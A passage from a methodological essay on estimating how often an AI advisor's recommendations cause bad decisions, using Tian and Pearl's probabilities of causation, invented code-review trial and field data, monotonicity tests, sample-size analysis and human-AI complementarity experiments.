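The field log gives the 100 and the 80, and subtracting them from the trial totals gives the other two figures. The advice does harm when engineers ask for it, but would do much good on the changes where they don't. Perhaps they consult the reviewer about unfamiliar code, where it makes mistakes they can't spot, and skip it on routine changes, where it would catch their own.

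The raw field log doesn't show this because engineers consult the reviewer on the easier changes. Without the reviewer, only about 12% of those changes would fail, compared with 20% of the others. With it, 17% fail, which looks good beside the 20% but is worse than the 12%.

The same table suggests that the team should show the reviewer's advice on every change. The team makes 180 bad decisions per 1,000 when engineers choose whether to consult the reviewer. Removing it would reduce this to 150, and always showing its advice would reduce it to 120. So a high PN in the field isn't in itself a reason to remove a tool.

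It also shows when this method can establish that an AI caused anything. The lower bound on PN is above zero only if the team makes more bad decisions when its engineers are free to consult the AI than it would without the AI. In terms of the eight shares, P(Y = 1) − r₀ equals c₁ − p₁, the number of bad decisions the advice causes among the consulted changes minus the number it prevents there. If the AI causes 40 bad decisions among those changes but prevents 50, the lower bound is zero. The bound will be zero for most tools that people use well.

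### A drug that caused every death among its users

Tian and Pearl illustrate the combined bounds with a lawsuit against a drug manufacturer over the death of Mr A, who took the drug to relieve a symptom of his disease. The manufacturer cites a trial in which the drug raised the death rate only slightly. The plaintiff replies that the trial covers all patients with the symptom, whereas Mr A chose the drug himself and died while using it. The plaintiff offers field data on patients who made their own choice, but the manufacturer objects that these data are biased. The table gives deaths per 1,000 patients in each group.

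| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial | 16 | 14 |
| Field | 2 | 28 |

From the trial alone, someone might estimate the probability that the drug caused the death as (16 − 14) / 16, or 0.125, which epidemiologists call the *excess risk ratio*. The field data favor the manufacturer even more, since users of the drug died far less often than non-users.

Together, the trial and field data give a PN of exactly 1. According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 patients would die without the drug. The field data cover equal numbers of users and non-users, so the 28 deaths among 1,000 non-users are 14 per 1,000 patients overall. Those deaths account for every patient who would have died without the drug, so none of the users would have died without it. The drug must therefore have killed the two users who died. The terminally ill patients had all avoided the drug, which is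 why its users seemed so healthy.

Tian and Pearl say they contrived these numbers to show what the bounds can do. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. If 27 non-users had died in the field instead of 28, the lower bound on PN would fall from 1 to 0.5, because the calculation divides a tiny difference by the tiny share of patients who took the drug and died.

In another artificial example, Mueller and Pearl give men and women identical trial results: about 49% survive with a drug and 21% without it. When they add a survey in which 70% of each sex choose the drug, the bounds shrink to single values. The drug saves 28% of women and harms none, while it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. They note that the bounds shrink this far only because of the particular combination of data.

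A wider range can still be enough for a decision. Mueller (2021), in *Estimating Individualized Causes of Effects by Leveraging Population Data*, supposes that vaccine is scarce in a region and should go to people who would survive with it and die without it. His invented trial data limit the share of such people to between 20% and 57% among the old and between 10% and 55% among the young. Field data could narrow these ranges to between 20% and 40% for the old and between 40% and 55% for the young. The young would then get priority, although the average benefit in the trial was twice as large for the old.

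### Exact values under monotonicity

The bounds become single values if the advice never prevents a bad decision. With p₁ and p₀ equal to zero, the linear programme has only one solution:

PNS = r₁ − r₀

PN = [P(Y = 1) − r₀] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = [r₁ − P(Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0)

Under monotonicity, the formulas for PN and PS are the lower bounds given earlier. For PN, this is because the lower bound measures caused minus prevented cases among the consulted changes, and monotonicity rules out prevented cases. In the invented data, the formula for PNS gives −0.03. A share can't be negative, so monotonicity can't hold there.

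If exogeneity holds as well, the field data alone give the two rates, because people who had the advice are then comparable to people who didn't:

PNS = P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)

PN = [P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)] / P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1 − 1/RR

PS = [P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)] / [1 − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)]

PN is now the excess risk ratio. Epidemiologists often call this ratio the attributable fraction and treat it as the probability that an exposure caused a case of disease. Tian and Pearl object to the name, because the ratio is a purely statistical comparison and measures attribution only if both assumptions hold. Where monotonicity holds but exogeneity doesn't, they add a correction to it:

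PN = excess risk ratio + [P(Y = 1 | X = 0) − r₀] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

The correction, which can be large, compares outcomes among people who chose to go without the advice with the outcomes if everyone went without it. In the invented field log, the excess risk ratio is negative (−0.20) because engineers who consulted the reviewer did better than those who didn't. The correction is (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.10 = 0.50. Adding the two gives a lower bound of 0.30 on PN.

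Tian and Pearl summarise what an analyst can learn about PN from each combination of data and assumptions:

| Assumptions | Trial data only | Field data only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exogeneity and monotonicity | excess risk ratio | excess risk ratio | excess risk ratio |
| Exogeneity only | bounds | bounds | bounds |
| Monotonicity only | nothing | nothing | corrected excess risk ratio |
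| Neither | nothing | nothing | bounds |

Exogeneity here refers to how people come to have the advice in ordinary work. If they choose it for reasons related to the outcome, a trial alone gives no information about PN for their failures, because it doesn't show when they would have chosen the advice. Most organisations that let staff use an AI advisor freely are in the bottom row, and they will learn nothing about PN unless they collect both trial and field data.

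A team with both trial and field data can also check exogeneity. If it held, the bad-decision rates in the two would match. In the example, the rates are 17% and 20% in the field and 12% and 15% in the trial.

### Sampling error and sample size

The formulas treat every rate as exactly known, but a team has to estimate each one from a limited number of cases. In *Probabilities of Causation: Adequate Size of Experimental and Observational Samples* (2022), Ang Li, Ruirui Mao and Pearl calculate that 6,147 trial cases and 6,147 field cases are enough to estimate the bounds on PNS to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Cheng, Mao and colleagues reduce this to 1,921 of each in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026). The older rule adds up the largest possible error in each rate, while the newer one allows for independent errors partly cancelling out.

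Both numbers are for the worst case. In simulations by Cheng and colleagues, the average error was below 5 points with fewer than 300 cases of each kind. But a low average error can still include some bad samples. With 1,537 cases of each kind, Li and colleagues still found some estimated lower bounds above the true PNS.

A margin of 5 percentage points is too coarse for the invented team, whose PNS is between 3% and 12%. PN is even harder to estimate, because its formula divides by the share of cases that had the advice and went badly. That share is 0.10 here, so an error of one percentage point in the team's overall rate of bad decisions moves the lower bound on PN by about ten points.

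Suppose the field figures come from 1,000 changes and the trial had 1,000 changes without the advice, as above. The delta method, a standard approximation for the error of a ratio that Cheng and colleagues also use, then gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 60% for the lower bound on PN, so the estimate of 30% is barely distinguishable from zero. To reduce the margin of error to 10 points, the team would need about 9,000 field changes and another 9,000 in the trial's no-advice group. A large company may have that many code changes in a few months, but few organisations could run a trial this large on rarer decisions.

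The maximum and minimum in the formulas also bias the estimated bounds. Suppose that consulting the reviewer caused exactly as many bad decisions as it prevented. The true lower bound on PN would be zero, but about half of all samples would give a positive estimate by chance, and the formula would replace the negative estimates with zero, so the estimated lower bound would be too high on average. Deja (2026), in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, explains that estimated lower bounds are generally too high and upper bounds too low, so the range looks narrower than it is. The bias is worst when two candidates in a formula are nearly equal. The ordinary bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data, also fails when they are exactly equal, so Cheng and colleagues replace it with a numerical method designed for such cases.

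Deja's remedy is to split the data in two, using one half to choose the candidate and the other to calculate its value. In his simulations of bounds averaged over groups of similar cases, conventional 95% intervals contained the true bound in as few as 78.5% of samples in some settings, whereas his contained it in at least 93%. His intervals are wider, but a team that intends to blame somebody based on a lower bound should probably accept that.

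### One population, one tool, the same users

Step 1 of the derivation applied a rate from the trial to the field. This is valid only if both sets of data describe the same population, with the same kinds of change, engineers of the same skill and the same standard for a bad decision. Tian and Pearl call this assumption the basic axiom of controlled experiments, since no trial could support a general conclusion without it. Combined bounds depend heavily on this assumption because they are calculated from small differences between trial and field figures.

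Suppose the invented team ran its trial in a quiet month and logged its field data in the busy month before a product launch, when engineers working without the AI would have decided badly on 18% of changes instead of 15%. The correct lower bound on PN would then be zero, and the 30% would come entirely from the difference between the two months.

Comparing the trial data with the field data can reveal some mismatches. In the field, 80 of every 1,000 changes went badly without the advice and 320 went well without it, so if every change were made without it, between 8% and 68% would go badly. By the same reasoning, the rate with the advice must be between 10% and 50%. A trial result outside these limits would prove, sampling error aside, that the two sets of data are incompatible. But the limits are too wide to detect the change from 15% to 18%.

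The bounds on PN use only the field data and the trial's no-advice group, which doesn't use the tool. A team that upgrades its reviewer can therefore keep the old figure for unaided decisions and collect new field data, provided that the changes under review are similar and its engineers' unaided skill hasn't shifted, as doctors' may have in some of the colonoscopy studies. The upper bounds on PS and PNS also depend on the trial's results with advice, so the team would have to rerun that part of the trial to update them. It should also keep each version's field data separate, because a log that mixes two versions can't be used to compute PN for either one.

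People may also behave differently in a trial. Mueller and Pearl note that patients in a medical study have fears and expectations that affect how they respond, and that trials recruit by strict health criteria. If only the keenest engineers volunteer for the software trial, they may make fewer mistakes without the AI than their colleagues would. That would lower r₀ and make the AI look responsible for more failures than it caused.

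Field logs can also leave out some kinds of case, such as quick consultations that had no result, if nobody records them. *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for combining a trial with field data that have such gaps. The algorithm searches for models that fit the data and reports the range of values they imply. It can miss the models that imply the most extreme values, so the range may be somewhat narrower than the true bounds.

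The cleanest solution is to collect trial data and field data at the same time. Deja uses a design that randomly assigns people to get the treatment, go without it, or choose for themselves. The software team could show the AI's advice on a random third of its changes, hide it on another third, and let engineers choose whether to see it on the rest. All three groups would then contain the same mix of changes and engineers, in the same weeks and with the same version of the tool.

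This design still assumes that a case turns out the same whether somebody assigned the advice or the engineer chose it. An engineer who asks for advice may read it more carefully than one who gets it without asking. An engineer who wants advice and can't have it may take more care over the change than if the tool had never existed, which would also lower r₀ and inflate the lower bound on PN.

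## Why a helpful AI breaks the monotonicity assumption

The exact formulas for PN, PS and PNS assume monotonicity, meaning that the advice never prevents a bad decision. But most organisations adopt an AI advisor hoping it will prevent some. If it does so even occasionally, the formulas give wrong answers, and the error grows as the advisor prevents more bad decisions.

### The term that monotonicity removes

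As the trial calculations showed, r₁ − r₀ equals the caused share minus the prevented share. Moving the prevented share to the other side gives

PNS = (r₁ − r₀) + prevented share

The first invented team made bad decisions on 10% of changes with the reviewer's advice and on 20% without it, and the reviewer prevented bad decisions on 14% of changes. So PNS is 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.04, which matches the 40 bad decisions per 1,000 that the reviewer caused in the four-way table.

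If a coin toss decides which changes get the advice, PN is PNS divided by r₁:

PN = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁ + prevented share / r₁

The first term is the excess risk ratio. For this team, the sum is −1.00 + 1.40 = 0.40. Under monotonicity, the prevented share is zero, so the monotone formula includes only the first term and gives a PN of −100%.

The next table uses invented figures to show what happens as a reviewer prevents more bad decisions. In every row, the reviewer causes 40 bad decisions per 1,000 and another 60 would be bad with or without it, so the true PN is always 40%.

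| Prevented per 1,000 | Bad without the advice | Bad with the advice | PN by the monotone formula | True PN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 8% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 40 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| 140 | 20% | 10% | −100% | 40% |

An analyst who trusted the formula would assign less of the blame to the tool as it improved, although its part in the failures hadn't changed. The second row is the most likely to mislead, because nobody will believe a probability of −100%, but 20% looks reasonable and is half the true figure.

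The same term is missing when engineers choose for themselves whether to consult the AI. Write p₁ for the share of all cases in which an engineer consulted it and it prevented a bad decision. Then

PN = [P(Y = 1) − r₀] / P(X = 1, Y = 1) + p₁ / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

For the second invented team, which has both a trial and a field log, PN is 0.30 + p₁ / 0.10. The data allow any p₁ from 0 to 0.07, so PN can be anywhere from 0.30 to 1. This range comes entirely from not knowing how often the advice prevented a bad deployment by the engineers who asked for it.

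Dropping monotonicity also means that dividing PNS by r₁ requires a stronger exogeneity assumption. Tian and Pearl call the advice exogenous if the engineer's choice to consult the AI is unrelated to each potential outcome taken separately. The division requires *strong exogeneity*, which means that the choice is also unrelated to the two outcomes taken together. Tossing a coin to decide whether to consult the AI guarantees both. Tian and Pearl prove that exogeneity implies strong exogeneity if monotonicity holds, but otherwise the advice can be exogenous without being strongly exogenous.

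Suppose engineers consult the AI on 500 of 1,000 changes, and that in each half 60 changes would be bad with the advice and 75 without it. The field and trial rates then match exactly. Suppose also that in the consulted half the 60 and the 75 are entirely different changes, while in the other half the 60 are all among the 75. The advice then causes 60 bad decisions per 1,000 changes, all in the consulted half. Dividing PNS by r₁ gives 0.06 / 0.12, or 50%, even though the advice caused every failure that followed it, and no comparison of rates could reveal the discrepancy.

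### Beating the unaided person is enough

Researchers who study people working with AI often aim for *complementarity*, in which a person with AI advice makes fewer errors than the person alone and than the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as a team loss below the smaller of the person's loss and the AI's. If each bad decision counts as a loss of one, the person's loss is r₀ and the team's is r₁. Complementarity then contradicts monotonicity, and the proof takes two lines:

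1. Complementarity requires r₁ < r₀.
2. The prevented share equals (r₀ − r₁) plus the caused share, which can't be negative, so the prevented share is above zero, whereas monotonicity requires it to be zero.

An AI tool breaks monotonicity whenever its users do better with it than without it. This holds even if it would do better still alone, because the proof doesn't use the AI's own error rate.

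A tool that brings no average improvement may also violate monotonicity. If a reviewer causes 30 bad decisions per 1,000 and prevents 30 others, the rate of bad decisions is the same with and without it. The reviewer in the second row of the table above does harm on average but still prevents 20 bad decisions. Assuming monotonicity means claiming that the tool has never prevented a mistake, which a vendor is unlikely to want to say and a critic would struggle to show.

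A tool that achieves complementarity can still do harm. Ferrario and colleagues point out that gains across a whole dataset can hide failures in a subgroup. For example, the software team might make fewer errors overall but more on payment code.

### What fails and what survives

Without monotonicity, the formulas that assume it no longer give exact values for PN and PS, but they still give lower bounds. The bounds that assume nothing about prevention remain valid, because they already allow for any number of prevented cases that fits the data.

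But for a helpful tool, that lower bound is often uninformative. In the second team's trial, the rates were 12% with the advice and 15% without it, so the monotone formula gives PN = (0.12 − 0.15) / 0.12 = −0.25. Every probability is at least 0, so a lower bound of −0.25 doesn't narrow the range of possible values for PN.

The opposite assumption, that the advice never turns a good decision bad, is false for the second team. Combining the trial and field log shows that the advice caused at least 30 of the 100 bad decisions that followed it in the field. The assumption would make the caused share and PN zero whatever the records contain, so a vendor who relies on it has assumed the conclusion.

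### A test for monotonicity

Tian and Pearl give a simple check that uses both kinds of data. If the advice never prevents a bad decision, then every case turns out at least as badly with it as without it. In the field each case has one of those two outcomes, depending on what the engineer chose. The field rate must therefore lie between the two trial rates:

r₁ ≥ P(Y = 1) ≥ r₀

The second team's field rate is 18%, so the test requires 0.12 ≥ 0.18 ≥ 0.15. The first inequality is false, so monotonicity fails. The trial alone was enough to rule it out, as is any trial that shows a tool helps on average.

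The field rate rules out the opposite assumption, that the advice never does harm. Under that assumption, the inequalities would be reversed, but the field rate would still have to lie between 12% and 15%, and it is 18%. So the reviewer must prevent some bad decisions and cause others. To fit the records, it must prevent at least 60 and cause at least 30 per 1,000 changes.

Passing the test proves nothing. Tian and Pearl show that any data that pass *could* have come from a situation without prevention, but the same data could also have come from one with a great deal of it. Suppose another invented team gives the advice on a random half of its changes and makes bad decisions on 15% of those and 12% of the rest. Its overall rate is 13.5%, which passes. Two quite different tables, per 1,000 changes, fit these results:

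| Kind of case | No prevention | Much prevention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad either way | 120 | 50 |
| Caused bad decision | 30 | 100 |
| Prevented bad decision | 0 | 70 |
| Good either way | 850 | 780 |
| PN | 20% | 67% |

A failed test has two possible explanations, as Tian and Pearl's example of the lawsuit over the drug illustrates. Their figures pass the test, with 16 deaths per 1,000 if everyone takes the drug, 15 in the field, and 14 if nobody takes it. If five users had died in the field instead of two, the field rate would have been 16.5 and the test would have failed. That could mean that the drug saves some patients, or that the trial recruited healthier patients than those in the field. Tian and Pearl suggest using the test to look for such a mismatch when researchers are certain on theoretical grounds that an exposure can't help anyone.

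The second software team's trial assigned changes to its two groups at random, so a mismatch can't explain why one group made bad decisions on 12% of changes and the other on 15%. Luck still might, because with 1,000 changes in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 6 percentage points. The evidence that the reviewer also does harm depends on the field rate of 18% being higher than 15%, and the example of the busy month showed that such a gap can arise even when the advice does no harm.

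### Caution and skill

Monotonicity is plausible for some tools under some standards. Suppose an AI reviewer's only effect is to make engineers more willing to release changes, and the team counts only faulty releases as bad decisions. Engineers would still release every faulty change they would have released without the advice, so the tool can cause bad decisions but can't prevent any, and the exact formulas would apply. They would no longer apply if the team also counted holding back a sound change as a bad decision, because the tool would prevent some of those.

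Most advisors also affect how well people tell faulty changes from sound ones. Economists have met this problem in studies that compare strict and lenient decision-makers, a kind of comparison that could help the software team learn about held changes. These studies often assume a form of monotonicity in which a strict decision-maker would hold everything a lenient one holds. That assumption is reasonable if people differ only in caution, but not if they also differ in skill.

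*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) examines how radiologists decide whether patients have pneumonia. If the radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in how readily they made the diagnosis, those who diagnosed more patients should have missed fewer cases. *Selection with Skills*, in which Chan describes the research, reports that these radiologists instead had higher *false omission rates*, meaning that a larger share of the patients they cleared turned out to be ill.

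Chan and colleagues' explanation is that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. Less skilled radiologists diagnose more readily to guard against this, but still miss more cases. A skilled radiologist may therefore diagnose a patient whom a less skilled colleague does not, even though the colleague diagnoses more people overall. In their estimated model, skill accounts for 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. They warn that studies that ignore differences in skill can reach highly misleading results.

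An engineer with an AI reviewer is more like a colleague with different skills than a bolder or more cautious version of the same engineer. The pair will catch some faults that the engineer would have missed working alone, but will also overlook some that the engineer would have found.

### Experiments in which advice both rescues and misleads

Early experiments had mixed results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed them in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. According to the summary in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people working with AI frequently did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and people found it harder to contribute when the AI was the stronger partner.

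Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then ran a larger test of their own, in which participants recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while unaided participants were right on 75.1%. The researchers were most interested in 280 sentences on which the checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, worked with different amounts of help. The table gives the accuracy of three groups on those 280 sentences.

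| What participants saw | Checker right | Checker wrong | All 280 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other two) | 69.8% |

The full output raised accuracy by about 15 points when the checker was right and lowered it by about 16 when the checker was wrong. The small overall gain could easily be chance. A rise of 15 points is impossible unless the advice rescued some judgements, and a fall of 16 is impossible unless it spoiled others. (The next step would be to assume monotonicity separately within each column, in opposite directions.)

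Another group saw only the list of search results and scored 68.7% overall, almost the same as the group with the full output. But its accuracy was about the same whether the checker was right or wrong, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored the list. The list probably changed few judgements, while the full output changed many in both directions. PN could therefore be close to zero for the list and high for the full output, but you couldn't tell this from their nearly equal overall scores alone.

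Showing only the evidence comes closest to advice that helps without harming. But the 64.0% figure for sentences the checker got wrong is an average, so a misleading quotation could still have led some people away from the right answer.

The balance of help and harm also shifted as participants gained practice. In a later round, unaided participants were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, and those who saw the checker's full output and its confidence were right on 70.0%. The advice now lowered accuracy on average, so the monotone formula gives a plausible-looking PN of 14%, but this is only a lower bound because the checker's correct verdicts presumably still prevented some errors.

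Jain and colleagues achieved complementarity only by dividing the work. They used the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people for the rest. Accuracy on the full set was 89.3% when the people worked unaided and 91.3% when they had seen the AI's evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When people judged every sentence with AI help, they were more accurate than unaided people but not more accurate than the AI alone. So the advice by itself did not achieve complementarity, but it still broke monotonicity.

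*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of problems, including long reading passages, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. On 122 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, participants saw its two likeliest answers with brief explanations. Their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for unaided participants and 37.7% for the model. On questions the model got right, participants' accuracy rose from 43.5% without help to 60.9% with it. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

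This time wrong advice did no harm on average, but it may still have harmed some answers. Xu and colleagues also compared majority votes question by question, over a larger set of 191 questions. The unaided majority was wrong on 24 questions that the majority shown a correct suggestion got right, and right on 15 that the majority shown two incorrect suggestions got wrong. Ten of the 24 came from the long reading passages, where a suggestion could direct people to the relevant part. Eight of the 15 were factual questions that required web searches.

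These counts are suggestive, but they aren't counts of prevented and caused cases. Different people cast the two votes, and only a few voted on each question, so some majorities would have flipped even without advice.

A follow-up by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, covers 3,957 items and 416 raters. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. When raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, committee accuracy barely changed overall, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness and fell by 26 points on a set of factual questions.

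Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational and don't claim to have measured the effect of the advice. They also sorted the items by Sonnet's answers in a separate benchmark run, and those answers could differ from the suggestions raters saw. On the factual questions, only the benchmark version, not the assistant, could search the web. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but the pattern resembles the one in the fact-checking study.

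### Where rescues and harm come from

An AI can rescue a decision only if it is right where the person would be wrong, and it can mislead only if it is wrong where the person would be right. Both depend on disagreement. Shi and colleagues' data show how much of each is available, because they recorded the answers of unaided committees and of Sonnet on the same items. Imagine a committee that always adopts Sonnet's answer. Its result with the advice is then Sonnet's result, so the records contain both potential outcomes:

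| Kind of case | Share of items |
| --- | --- |
| Bad either way | 22.0% |
| Caused bad decision | 12.7% |
| Prevented bad decision | 15.5% |
| Good either way | 49.8% |

Always following Sonnet would cut the error rate from 37.5% to 34.7%. Of that 34.7%, 12.7 percentage points would be errors caused by following it, which gives a PN of 37%. The formula that assumes monotonicity would give −8%. Real raters don't always follow the AI, so these figures describe an extreme policy, but they show that a small average gain can combine many prevented errors with many new ones.

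If people and AI tend to fail on the same cases, there are fewer cases where the AI can rescue or harm a decision. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study what this means for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. In their model, a person and an AI each make a noisy estimate of some quantity, and the person knows only that the covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth is at least δ. Byun and Wilder ask whether any way of using the AI's estimate is guaranteed to beat ignoring it. Ignoring it means deciding alone, so a guaranteed gain would also guarantee that the AI improves some decisions.

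If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the answer is yes. The person removes from the AI's estimate whatever their own estimate already predicts, and adds a small fraction of the remainder to their own. If the errors may be positively correlated, with a covariance of up to γ, such a rule exists only when

γ < δ × (the share of the variance in the person's estimate that is noise)

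The more the AI's errors coincide with the person's, the better the AI has to be, or the worse the person, to guarantee a gain. Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of language models and found that the two sets of errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. A gain is still possible when errors are correlated, but it's harder to guarantee in advance.

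The effect of advice also depends on how people use it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) split the value of advice into two parts. One is the improvement a perfect reasoner could get by adding the AI's information to the person's own. The other is a penalty for combining the two badly. Advice makes decisions worse on average when the penalty is larger than the improvement.

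Their main example of combining information badly is *correlation neglect*, in which people treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. Suppose an engineer thinks a change is as likely to be sound as faulty. The tests pass, which raises the odds that it is sound to 4 to 1. The engineer releases only at 10 to 1 or better, so would hold the change. The AI reviewer, which has read only the same test results, recommends releasing it. The engineer mistakes this for new evidence of equal strength, multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and releases the change.

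The true odds are still 4 to 1. Out of every ten changes that the engineer releases only because of the advice, eight are sound and two are faulty, so the advice prevents eight bad decisions and causes two. But the engineer's threshold of 10 to 1 implies that one faulty release is as bad as ten needless delays, and by that standard the advice does more harm than good. Monotonicity fails here even though the tool is harmful, and counting bad decisions would make the tool look helpful.

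Amin and colleagues find that the effect of an AI's advice depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, advice helps even people who neglect correlation. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes these people's decisions worse, and only a stronger one produces complementarity. With high overlap, they never reach complementarity, and either the person alone or the AI alone does better. In all three cases, a sufficiently capable AI does best alone unless people get better at using it.

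Someone who combined the information perfectly would never do worse on average by seeing the advice, but would still make some bad decisions because of it. If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and nothing indicates which is right in a given case, the person's best policy is to always follow the AI. This cuts bad decisions from 30% to 10%. The person alone would have been right in 70% of the remaining bad decisions, so PN is 70%.

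## Splitting cases by whether the advice was right

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the fact-checker's full output raised accuracy when the checker was right and lowered it when the checker was wrong, and the two effects almost cancelled. The same can happen in the software team's trial. Engineers made bad decisions on 12% of changes with the AI reviewer's advice and on 15% without it, so the lower bound on PN was zero. But these rates combine changes where the advice was right with changes where it was wrong. If the team separates the two groups, the lower bound rises well above zero.

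### Running the AI on every case

To learn what the reviewer would recommend on every change in the trial, the team runs it on each change before tossing the coin, saves the output, and shows it to the engineer only if the coin lands heads. Advice is wrong if following it would be a bad decision, either releasing a change with a serious fault or holding a sound one. The team's audit of held changes shows whether a change was sound when the release records don't.

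Because the recommendation is made before the toss, whether it is right can't depend on whether anyone sees it. The two halves of the trial therefore contain about the same mix of right and wrong advice, so changes with wrong advice in one half can be fairly compared with those in the other.

When Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the language model Llama 3 on bail decisions, they set it to always return the same answer to the same prompt. Saving the output is even safer, because a model rerun months later may answer differently. Shi and colleagues had this problem when they sorted items by a separate run of Sonnet. A chat assistant is harder to handle because its answer depends on what the engineer asks. The team could classify its opening recommendation, but not the conversation that follows.

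The table splits the invented trial, with 1,000 changes in each half.

| | Changes in each half | Bad with the advice | Bad without the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice wrong | 150 | 90 | 45 |
| Advice right | 850 | 30 | 105 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 150 |

When the advice was wrong, engineers who saw it made 45 more bad decisions than engineers who didn't, so the advice must have caused at least 45. When it was right, engineers who saw it made 75 fewer, so it may have caused none. So at least 45 of the 120 bad decisions made with the advice would have been good without it, and the lower bound on PN is 45/120, or 37.5%. The harm didn't show in the unsplit trial because the reduction in bad decisions from right advice was larger than the increase from wrong advice.

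Nothing in this calculation assumes monotonicity. It applies the ordinary trial bound to each group and adds the results. With g for a group, and the rates taken over all changes in each half, the bound is

PN ≥ [sum over g of max{0, P(Y₁ = 1, g) − P(Y₀ = 1, g)}] / P(Y₁ = 1)

The upper bound is still 100%. Of the 150 changes that followed wrong advice, 105 would have gone well without it. That is more than the 90 that failed, so the advice could have caused all 90 failures. The same reasoning applies to the 30 failures after right advice.

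A team reviewing an incident usually knows whether the advice was wrong, and can then use the PN figure for that group alone. At least 45 of the 90 failures that followed wrong advice would not have happened without that advice, so PN for such a failure is at least 50%. For a failure that followed right advice, the lower bound on PN is zero.

Sampling error is smaller here than for the bound that combined trial and field data. The delta method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 52% for the bound of 37.5%. A trial of this size is therefore enough to show that the reviewer causes some of the failures, which the unsplit trial couldn't show at any size.

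### Conditional monotonicity

The trial rules out ordinary monotonicity, since the advice clearly prevents some bad decisions. But a weaker assumption, *conditional monotonicity*, may still be reasonable. It requires monotonicity only within each group of cases, and the direction can differ between groups. Here it would mean that right advice never turns a good decision bad, and wrong advice never turns a bad decision good.

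Suppose the team accepts only the first part. The 30 failures after right advice would then have happened anyway. The advice caused somewhere between 45 and 90 of the failures after wrong advice, so PN lies between 37.5% and 75%. If the team accepts the second part as well, wrong advice prevented nothing, the number caused is exactly 45, and PN is exactly 37.5%. The four-way table is then complete:

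| Kind of case | Advice wrong | Advice right | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad either way | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Caused bad decision | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Prevented bad decision | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Good either way | 60 | 745 | 805 |

For a choice between two options, both parts amount to the claim that seeing a recommendation never makes an engineer do the opposite. When the advice is wrong, following it is the bad decision, so the advice could prevent that decision only by pushing the engineer away from the option it recommends. Right advice could cause a bad decision only in the same way, since the bad decision is then the option it didn't recommend.

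People sometimes react against advice. For example, an engineer is about to release a faulty change and the reviewer wrongly approves it, but the reviewer's explanation mentions a configuration file the engineer had forgotten. The engineer looks again, finds the fault and holds the change. In the opposite case, an engineer would have held a faulty change because of a vague worry. The reviewer also recommends holding it, but gives a plainly mistaken reason. The engineer has seen many false alarms from this tool, and so dismisses the warning, forgets the original worry and releases the change.

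Such exceptions affect PN in only one direction. Wrong advice causes 45 more bad decisions than it prevents, so each rescue by wrong advice implies another bad decision that wrong advice caused. Each time right advice misleads someone, that adds one directly. So

PN = (45 + rescues by wrong advice + harms by right advice) / 120

So 37.5% is the true PN if both assumptions hold and a lower bound if either fails. Someone defending the reviewer can't lower it by arguing that some users do the opposite of what they are advised. If the team thinks wrong advice prevents at most 10 bad decisions per 1,000 and right advice causes at most 5, it can put PN between 37.5% and 50%.

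The trial offers a partial check of both assumptions. If wrong advice never prevents a bad decision, engineers who see it can't do better than those who don't. They do much worse, making bad decisions on 60% of these changes compared with 30%. If right advice never causes a bad decision, engineers who see it can't do worse than those who don't, and they make bad decisions on 3.5% of changes compared with about 12%. These results are consistent with both assumptions, but they could easily hide a few cases where wrong advice prevented a bad decision or right advice caused one.

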